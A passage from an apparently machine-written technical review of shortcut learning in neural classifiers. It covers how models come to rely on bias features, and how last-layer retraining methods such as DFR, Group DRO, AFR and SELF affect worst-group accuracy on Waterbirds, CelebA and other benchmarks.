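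Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a model can rely more on a bias feature than on a perfect core feature, even without hard examples. Their core feature equals the label, their bias feature is B times larger and matches the label in 90% of training examples, and the other inputs are noise. With B = 10, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs fitted every training example. But when the bias feature matched only 10% of test labels, the model's test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

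The head again relies on the bias feature because doing so keeps its weights small. A small weight on the large bias feature is enough to classify the majority correctly, and weights on the noise inputs can do the same for the minority. With d inputs, weights built from the minority's noise raise the minority's margins in proportion to d but disturb the majority's only in proportion to √d. The theorem requires a minority of less than a tenth of the data, enough noise inputs and a large enough B. It does not require more parameters than examples, so it can apply to a head with far fewer weights than there are training images.

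The proposed remedy is a loss that penalises very large margins and so pushes all examples towards the same margin. When there are more examples than inputs, any linear classifier with exactly equal margins in this model uses only the core feature. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses on real networks, using group labels in the validation data for tuning:

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
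|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Best of the four losses | 80.5% | 82.8% | 69.9% |

All four losses beat ERM on all three datasets, though with only two runs of each. The Waterbirds figure is still well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with a new head, but they had the advantage of balanced data.

The role of weight penalties is less clear. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing. If so, a strong penalty would help, but it hurt on Waterbirds and in the regression theory.

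### Early learning and slow correction

The maximum-margin solution describes the limit of infinite training, but real training stops earlier, when the head may still have weight on bias features that it gained early on.

At the start of training, all scores are close to zero, so every example has about the same influence on the weights. If the bias feature matches the label in a fraction p of examples, the first steps push its weight up in proportion to 2p − 1. Minority examples, where the feature and label disagree, later push the weight back down, but this correction slows because the gradients shrink as the margins grow. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second source of failure a *statistical skew*.

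The four-point task shows how slow the correction is. With the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, the average loss for core weight a and bias weight b is

e^(−a) × [p e^(−b) + (1 − p) e^b].

The bracket is smallest at b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95. The bias weight settles near this value, while the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time, so halving the bias feature's share requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar rate for all their easy tasks without geometric skew.

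They also isolated the effect in real networks by copying the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies add no new points, so they leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged. But both a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs relied more on the bias feature when the copies were included.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, analyse the same competition with the logistic loss, assuming that separate parts of the network respond to the core and bias features. At p = 0.95, the best contribution from the bias part is 2.94 before the network has learned anything about the core feature. At that point, the gradient for the core feature is only 19% of what it would be without the correlation. As the core contribution grows, the best bias contribution falls towards 1.47. (Qiu and colleagues write that it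 falls to zero in the limit, but minimising their formula gives half the starting value. Only its share of the total score goes to zero.)

Which feature a network learns faster depends on the features' magnitudes as well as their correlations with the label. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, show that in the first steps of training a two-layer network with squared loss, a feature's contribution grows with its correlation times the square of its magnitude. In a balanced two-class task where the bias feature matches the label in 95% of examples, a bias feature of the same magnitude as the core feature grows only 90% as fast, so it needs a larger magnitude to grow faster than the core feature. When they trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on coloured digits, colour almost completely determined its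 output for the first two passes through the data.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze how the encoder and head train together. A hidden unit's weight on the bias feature and the head's weight on that unit soon take the same sign. Each then increases the other's gradient, so the bias feature grows exponentially. Once the majority examples have large margins, their gradients shrink, which leaves little gradient for learning the core feature.

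LaBonte and Muthukumar use a simplified analysis of a single hidden unit to estimate how long the core feature takes to overtake the bias feature when the share of exceptions is constant. By their estimate, it takes about three times as long with 1% exceptions as with 5%.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports the same pattern on CivilComments, where the minority group was toxic comments that mention Black people. In an ordinary classifier, gradients from the majority group soon vanished, while those from the minority group started high and then decayed too. This fits the gradient account, but it does not show whether the network fitted the minority group by learning the core feature or by memorising examples.

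### Evidence from the head itself

Most of these experiments trained the encoder and head together, so they cannot show how much of the reliance arises in the head. Sagawa and colleagues came closer to isolating the head's role in a 2020 experiment. They froze a pretrained ResNet-18, passed its Waterbirds features through a fixed random layer and trained only a linear head on the result, upweighting the minority. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 random features and at least 42.4% with enough random features to fit every training image. The pretrained encoder was the same in both cases, so its training cannot explain the difference.

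Qiu and colleagues examined the head's weights directly in two-layer networks trained on strings of bits. When the bias feature was strongly correlated with the label, the weights on units that respond to it stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a weight penalty. When the bias feature matched only about 60% of labels, these weights shrank as the network learned the core feature.

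## How does last-layer retraining work, and how much bias does it remove?

To repair a biased classifier, *last-layer retraining* keeps the trained encoder frozen and fits a new head, as in the decoding experiments, then uses that head for the classifier's predictions. The best-known version is *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022. DFR fits the head on data in which all groups are the same size, so the bias feature doesn't predict the label in that data.

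### The procedure

DFR needs a training set, which can be skewed and lack group labels, and a smaller held-out set with group labels. In the benchmark experiments, the held-out set is the validation set.

1. Train the whole network on the training set with ERM.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder. Run each held-out example through the encoder, store its feature vector, and rescale every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
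3. Keep all the held-out examples in the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression on this balanced subset, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, step 4 minimises

(1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

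where zᵢ is the rescaled feature vector of example i, m is the size of the subset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images from each of the four groups, or 532 in total, far fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Many different heads therefore fit the subset perfectly, and the penalty determines which one training selects. The L1 (absolute-value) penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so many weights become exactly zero and the head ignores those features. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

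The repeated draws help because a single balanced subset leaves out most of the data. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images but only 182 blond men, so one subset uses 728 images. A single head reached about 85% accuracy in the worst group. Averaging three heads raised this to 88.6%, and further draws added little. Because the heads are linear, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores.

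The only setting to tune is the penalty strength, λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fit heads with seven values of λ on half of the validation set and choose the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on the whole validation set. On Waterbirds, the second half has only about 66 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 1.5 points.

The procedure is cheap. Once the features of 1.2 million images are in storage, fitting a new head takes minutes on one graphics processor.

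### Benchmark results

Kirichenko and colleagues report these accuracies before and after retraining:

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Mean, ERM | Mean, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Last-layer retraining nearly closes the gap between mean and worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets, reducing it from 23 points to about 1 on Waterbirds and from 48 to 3 on CelebA. On the two text datasets, it reduces the gap by a little over half, leaving 17 points on CivilComments. These gaps measure bias only indirectly, because one group may be harder to classify than another for reasons unrelated to the bias feature.

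Mean accuracy falls by about four or five points on three of the datasets and by less than one point on MultiNLI. The mean weights each group by its share of the skewed training set, so ignoring the bias feature lowers it somewhat. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the correlation holds when people use the classifier.

The details of ERM training affect worst-group accuracy much less after DFR than before it. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, the ERM networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After DFR, it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%, and the network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%.

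Retraining more of the network on the same balanced data did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues reinitialised and retrained progressively larger parts of it:

| Retrained part | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

A shortage of data could produce this pattern even if the encoder could still be improved, because a few hundred images are enough to fit a penalised linear head but far too few to train millions of weights from scratch.

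### Comparison with Group DRO

The standard of comparison in 2022 was *group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n_g examples in group g.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that group counts more in later updates.

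Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective alone does little for a large network. Such a network can fit every training example, so the loss falls close to zero in all groups and Group DRO has almost nothing to correct. With ordinary settings, Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA it reached 41.1%, the same as ERM.

Group DRO worked much better when a strong penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every training image. Under this penalty, ERM lost accuracy on the smallest groups. Its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images fell to 35.7%, while Group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. On test images, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Stopping training early had a similar effect, giving 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

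Accuracy also drops more from training to test images for small groups. With the strong penalty, it dropped 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is tuned, so that training gives small groups more weight.

The comparison with DFR depends on which data each method may use. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set and uses the validation set only to choose settings. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, but it trains the head on that data. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two versions of DFR that fit the head on training data and so use the same data as Group DRO:

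| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR, head fitted on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| DFR, head fitted on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| The same, minority groups withheld from the encoder | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Fitting the head on examples the encoder was trained on works less well than fitting it on new ones, especially on CelebA and CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that an encoder fits its training examples closely, so the features of minority examples in the training set differ from those of new minority examples at test time.

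The last row supports this explanation. Its encoder never saw the minority groups, and only the head was fitted on them. Accuracy rose on three of the four datasets even though the encoder had less data. On CivilComments, the ERM network trained without the minority groups scored 8.4% on its worst group, and a new head raised this to 66.5%.

With the same data as Group DRO, this version matches it on CelebA but scores 1.5 to 4.7 points lower on the other datasets. DFR's reported match with Group DRO therefore depends partly on training with validation examples. Spread Spurious Attribute is a closer comparison because it also trains on the validation set, whose group labels it uses to infer those of the training set. It scored 89.0%, 89.8%, 76.6% and 69.9% on the four datasets, so it and DFR each score higher on two.

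### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Each of the four benchmarks has a single known bias feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to networks trained on ImageNet, which rely on backgrounds and textures even though no one built correlations with these features into the data.

The background experiment used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and a version of it with each object pasted onto a random background. The baseline was a head fitted on 45,000 ordinary images, using a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This head classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds but only 86% on random ones, so the encoder evidently represented the objects better than you would infer from the 86%.

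Kirichenko and colleagues fitted other heads on images with random backgrounds, either alone or mixed with ordinary images. To compare the heads, they replaced each test image's background in seven ways and counted how often the prediction changed. Predictions changed in 12.5% of cases with the baseline head, 7.6% with the head fitted on random backgrounds alone, and 6.9% with the head fitted on the mixture, so retraining removed somewhat less than half of the changes. The head fitted on the mixture also kept most of the baseline's accuracy on ordinary images. The small loss is unsurprising, since backgrounds help identify the objects in those images.

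The texture experiment leaves much more for the encoder to explain. It uses images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network's *shape bias* is the share of its decisions that follow the shape. To encourage attention to shape, Geirhos and colleagues had created Stylized ImageNet in 2018, which replaces the textures of ImageNet photographs with those of paintings. Kirichenko and colleagues compared networks trained entirely on these images with an ordinary network that received only a new head:

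| Trained part | Images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| New head only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| New head only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

A new head trained only on stylised images achieves 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60 achieved by training the whole network. An ordinary ImageNet encoder therefore contains some shape information that its own head underuses. But no head fitted this way comes close to a network that learned its features from stylised images, so the head does not account for the whole bias here.

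When the training data include both kinds of image, the new head instead achieves about two thirds of the increase in shape bias that whole-network training does, although that increase is much smaller with this data. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, the new head gains only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for whole-network training.

Kirichenko and colleagues make the stronger claim that the last layer largely determines shape bias, based on another of Geirhos and colleagues' networks. This network was trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Its shape bias is only 20.5%, yet it transfers better to other tasks, which suggests that it has good shape features. However, fine-tuning can change the encoder as well as the head, so this result doesn't show how much of the low shape bias is due to the head.

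### Does robust training improve the encoder?

Group DRO changes every layer of the network, so its success could come from better features, a better head, or both.

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues separated the encoder's effect from the head's. They trained networks with ERM and with Group DRO, measured worst-group accuracy with each network's own head, and then applied DFR to both encoders. If Group DRO learned better core features, its encoder should still give higher worst-group accuracy once both have new heads.

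| Dataset | ERM, own head | ERM, new head | Group DRO, own head | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

(The paper's main text rounds three of the Waterbirds figures differently, to 68.8%, 90.6% and 90.0%.)

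When each encoder keeps its original head, Group DRO leads ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. With new heads, the two encoders are within two points of each other on every dataset, and ERM is slightly ahead on two of them. The gap is this small even though Izmailov and colleagues tuned Group DRO extensively for worst-group accuracy and ERM hardly at all.

A new head also barely improves the best Group DRO networks, whose own heads already weight the features well. The exception is FMOW, where the validation and test images are more recent than the training images. A head fitted on validation data can adapt to the newer images as well as to the groups.

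The evidence indicates that Group DRO helps mainly by learning a better head. This evidence is weakest on Waterbirds, where ImageNet pretraining limits how much the two training methods can differ, and stronger on CelebA, FMOW and MultiNLI.

On CivilComments, replacing Group DRO's own head with one retrained by DFR lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the encoder unchanged, so DFR had not found the best head for those features. Accuracy with a new head is therefore a lower bound on what an encoder can support, and differences of a point or two between encoders mean little. Comparing encoders this way also does not measure how much each one mixes core and bias features.

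### Training length, weight penalties and ordinary accuracy

The same comparison can show whether other training choices affect the encoder or the head. Early stopping, which Group DRO needs on several datasets, mostly affects the head. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that Group DRO scored 66.3% after full training and 90.6% with early stopping. With new heads, the scores were 90.4% and 91.1%. The researchers suggest that late in training, the head gives more weight to bias features while the encoder keeps its information about core features.

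This holds better for some methods than for others. When each group was sampled equally often during training on CelebA, early stopping still made a 4.4-point difference after the head was replaced.

Five epochs of ERM training (passes through the training data) were enough for nearly the best result with a new head, and longer training neither helped nor hurt. *Corner Cases* (2025), however, found that DFR worked best on an ERM network trained for 20 epochs on its benchmark, which tests how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet-trained networks.

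Penalties on large weights also mainly affect the head, at least at moderate strengths. On CelebA, the network trained without a penalty had the worst accuracy with its original head, about five points below the best setting, but the best accuracy with a new head. FMOW was the only image dataset on which a penalty seemed to improve the encoder.

Very strong penalties damage the encoder too. On MultiNLI, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 23.4% with the original head and from 73.8% to 39.9% with a new one.

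The choice of network matters more than any of these settings. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on FMOW, with many architectures and kinds of pretraining. On all three datasets, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the relation was nearly linear. The relation was much weaker before retraining, when many Waterbirds networks scored about 20% in their worst group whatever their mean accuracy.

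The best network was a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuned on the standard one. With a new head, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Its Waterbirds result is six points better than the ResNet-50's, a larger gain than Group DRO produced in any of the encoders.

The chest X-ray dataset was an exception. It includes no healthy patients with a drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not balance the groups and instead retrained the last layer on all the validation data. This raised the ERM network's worst-group AUC only from 68.8% to 71.6%, and many other networks did not improve consistently.

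### Later tests

Later comparisons mostly confirm DFR's benchmark results. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, still describe it as the best-performing method of its kind. They note that equal group sizes in the held-out data are often close to the best choice, but not always. They also note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, which could explain part of the remaining 7% worst-group error. The wrong labels probably don't explain much of it, since ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on the same test.

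A network with high worst-group accuracy can still be influenced by the bias feature. Chew and Wang (*Deep Attention Reweighting*, 2026) measured that influence directly on images that stack a handwritten digit on a photograph. They swapped either the photograph or the digit for one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The *Core Effect Percentage* (CEP) is the share of the total change that comes from swapping the core part, here the photograph.

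The CEP was 69.9% for an ERM network, 81.6% after DFR, and 95.6% for a network whose training data had no correlation between digit and label. By this measure, DFR closed a little under half of the gap. This result is compatible with DFR's high accuracy on other datasets, because a score can shift without changing the predicted class. The result comes from one artificial dataset, in a paper that proposes a competing method.

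DFR is less reliable when minority examples are very scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on nine image datasets, eight of which had only eight training images in the smallest group. The new head was therefore fitted on just 32 images. They compared it with Group DRO, which they applied to the same biased networks and which could change every layer. These are four of the nine results for the worst group:

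| Dataset | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| CelebA smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Squares is a synthetic dataset in which the brightness of the background is the bias feature. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the bias feature is a colour difference between hospitals. "Symmetric" means that both classes have a small minority group. Group DRO had the higher worst-group accuracy on seven of the nine datasets. DFR did best on Follicles, the only dataset with more data for the new head (93 images per group).

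These figures understate what DFR can do. Delzer and Bender fitted the head on training images that the encoder had already seen, which they acknowledge probably made DFR less effective, and they used no penalty on the weights. The validation sets had only two images in each minority group, so deciding when to stop training was unreliable for both methods. Group DRO led on only five datasets and DFR on four by average accuracy over the groups, the measure they used to decide when to stop.

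## Why does retraining the last layer help, and does it need group labels?

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found that fitting a new head improved worst-group accuracy on some benchmarks even when the data used to fit it had the same group imbalance as the training data. They called this a "free lunch". The natural explanation for DFR's success is that it fits the new head on balanced groups, but that does not account for this gain.

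### A gain from equally imbalanced data

LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it and fitted a new head on the other 5%. They sampled each class equally often in both stages, but did nothing about the groups within a class. They also tried fitting the new head on examples that the encoder had already seen. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

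| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network on all the data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Network on 95%, new head on the other 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |
| Network on all the data, new head on the same data | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |

The split gained 20 points on CivilComments and 8 on CelebA without any additional data or labels. On MultiNLI it lost 3 points, which the researchers attribute to the encoder having too little data. (A second table in the paper gives different figures for the split, including 77.4% on Waterbirds, so the Waterbirds result is unclear.)

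Fitting a new last layer on examples already used to train the encoder made almost no difference, so the gain depends on using new examples. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain why.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

Class labels are easier to get than group labels, because every labelled training set has them. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of fitting a head on half of the validation set:

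| Data for the new head | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they come | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes also changes the group proportions. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA but about 6% of its blond people, so giving the blond class half the total weight raises their share to about 3%. It also removes the head's general tendency to predict "not blond". MultiNLI's three classes are already the same size, so class balancing has no effect there. On Waterbirds, retraining works well even on unbalanced data, because bird type and background are not linked in the validation set.

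Retraining the head can help even with few examples from the worst group. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues started from 92 images per group and replaced three quarters of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.7% to 78.2%, still far above the 44.1% of ordinary ERM. On CivilComments, removing all but 2.5% of the worst group's examples lowered worst-group accuracy by less than a percentage point.

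When the weights in the loss do the balancing, the ratio of class sizes can be too small a correction. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that equalises the two classes' errors for a linear head with squared loss and Gaussian features. If the rare class is a share π of the data and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, its examples need the weight

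(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight that equalises the errors is 7, whereas the ratio of class sizes is 4. The two agree only when examples greatly outnumber features. If δ is above 2π, no weight equalises the errors.

### Choosing examples by disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues' other method, *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), finetunes the last layer on a small set of selected examples. Its most successful version selects the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples on which the final network's predicted probabilities differ most from those of a checkpoint from early in training. It requires class labels for those examples only, and finetunes the existing head on them with the classes balanced.

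A simple case shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose both networks compute the score ac + bs, where the core feature c and the bias feature s are each +1 or −1, and the weights a and b have the same sum in both networks but a different split. When the features agree, the score is a + b or its negative, so the networks give the same answer. When the features disagree, the score is a − b or its negative, so the networks' scores differ. LaBonte and colleagues prove a more general version. It does not matter which of the two networks relies more on the bias feature.

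SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 70.7% on MultiNLI, about the same as DFR. The other two datasets are more informative, because the share of worst-group examples among the selected points does not match the accuracy:

| Selection | CelebA accuracy | CelebA worst-group share | CivilComments accuracy | CivilComments worst-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 1% | 80.5% | 7% |
| Highest loss | 83.0% | 25% | 62.7% | 51% |
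| Disagreement | 83.9% | 2% | 79.1% | 24% |
| Groups balanced (DFR) | 87.0% | 25% | 81.8% | 25% |

On CelebA, selecting examples by disagreement yielded hardly any blond men, yet worked as well as a selection that was one-quarter blond men. On CivilComments, the examples with the highest loss came mostly from the worst group but helped little. The head classified only 0.4% of them correctly after the adjustment, so a linear head probably could not fit them without better features. Balancing the classes after selection gives rare examples more weight than their share of the selection, but both group balance and the choice of examples clearly matter.

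### Weighting examples by the first network's errors

*Automatic Feature Reweighting* (AFR) keeps all the held-out examples and gives more weight to those that the first network gets wrong. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and refit its head on the other 20%. (Shikai Qiu, the lead author, is not the GuanWen Qiu of *Complexity Matters*.) Example i has the weight

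μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γp̂ⱼ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, β(y) is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ controls how much errors count. A penalty keeps the new head close to the old one. With γ = 0, AFR is simply class balancing.

Consider an invented held-out set of 160 landbirds and 40 waterbirds, with 5% of each on the wrong background. Suppose the first network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for birds on their usual background, 0.4 for landbirds on water and 0.2 for waterbirds on land. With γ = 4, the exponential factors are 0.022, 0.202 and 0.449, and the groups' total weights are:

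| Group | Images | Share of images | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 152 | 76% | 47.5% | 28.3% |
| Landbird on water | 8 | 4% | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Waterbird on water | 38 | 19% | 47.5% | 28.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | 1% | 2.5% | 29.9% |

Each waterbird on land now counts about 80 times as much as a landbird on land. The class sizes account for a factor of 4 and the network's errors for a factor of 20. Qiu and colleagues found a similar result on the real Waterbirds data at γ = 4.4, where the four groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight.

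AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments. These results are within three points of DFR's except on CelebA, where DFR's is six points higher. The Waterbirds result is more impressive than the 92.6% from class balancing, because AFR fitted its head on skewed training data rather than on the more balanced validation set.

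The weighting falls short on CelebA because blond women are the second-worst group and outnumber blond men about 14 to 1. Raising γ enough to help the men gives the women too much weight, which lowers accuracy for people who are not blond. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weighting from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. The same procedure reached 86% with weights based on the true groups.

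AFR still uses group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength, but it needs few of them. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation examples gave it nearly its full gain, while DFR with the same five did worse than ERM. SELF also needs some group labels for tuning, but class-balanced retraining needs none.

### A rejected explanation: neural collapse

Hill and colleagues, including two of the three researchers behind the "free lunch" paper, tried to explain it in 2025. Their first hypothesis started from *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). If training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, the feature vectors of each class move closer to that class's mean. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found that this happens on training data but not on test data,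 in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022).

Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so they dominate the class mean. If the features collapsed, the 56 waterbirds on land would end up at almost the same point as the rest of their class. A head fitted to such features could separate the classes perfectly yet be unsuited to new waterbirds on land, whose features would lie elsewhere. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a new head fitted to them would be fitted to features like those of new images. Hill and colleagues proposed that gradient descent would then move this head towards the maximum-margin solution, which might ignore the bias feature.

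To test for collapse they used a measure called NC1:

NC1 = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of features around their own class's mean, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means. The ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, with one feature and two class means at +1 and −1, the variance between classes is 1. If the variance within classes is 0.5, NC1 is 0.25. NC1 falls to zero as the features collapse onto their class means.

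On all four benchmarks, NC1 dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

This is good evidence against full collapse, but it does not rule out a milder version of the idea. NC1 averages over whole classes, so a change in the features of a few dozen minority images would hardly affect it. Hill and colleagues also computed it on 100,352 numbers per image for ResNet-50, which is 49 image positions times 2,048 features. They therefore apparently measured the features before the averaging step that produces the head's 2,048 inputs, and the averaged features may vary less.

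The evidence did not support the maximum-margin part of the hypothesis either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new head had not converged to the maximum-margin solution. If margins explained the gain, groups with larger minimum margins on the held-out set should have higher test accuracy. The correlation between the two was about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, and close to zero on CivilComments.

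### Varying the balance in both stages

Hill and colleagues then tested whether group balance explains the gain. They removed examples until the minority group in each class was 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the size of the majority group. They did this separately for the training set and the held-out set, keeping the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the data set aside to train the other networks' new heads.

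Retraining gave a clear gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When it was less balanced, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy. A new head fitted at a given group ratio also did about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, most strikingly on CivilComments. Results on the two image datasets were similar when a small transformer replaced ResNet-50. Contrary to the general trend, accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

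The paper also reports correlations between the worst-group accuracy of the ERM networks and that of the retrained ones. They average 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. Each correlation is computed at a fixed held-out ratio, apparently across different training ratios. A high value means that retrained networks do better when the original training data were better balanced, which would not happen if the held-out ratio alone determined their accuracy. The correlations are weaker support than they look, and the finding that retraining stops helping when the two ratios are equal is stronger evidence.

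Without class balancing, a new head fitted on equally imbalanced data was also no better than ERM on any of the four standard benchmarks.

The "free lunch" result used the same class balancing in both stages. Hill and colleagues point out that LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by showing examples from rarer classes more often. When a whole network is trained this way on CelebA or CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy can collapse as training goes on. Refitting only the head avoids the collapse and recovers about the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network, so much of the gain came from a poor baseline. The gains on Waterbirds in the main comparison came from the better-balanced validation set.

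Group balance explains AFR well, since AFR's weights bring the groups closer to equality. It explains the "free lunch" less completely, because there the head gained from fresh examples at the same group ratio. That gain probably comes from avoiding the close fit to training examples that Kirichenko and colleagues blamed when DFR did worse on training data. Hill and colleagues also found a few combinations of balancing methods with which a new head beat every ERM network, and they suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter.

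### Is the head at fault?

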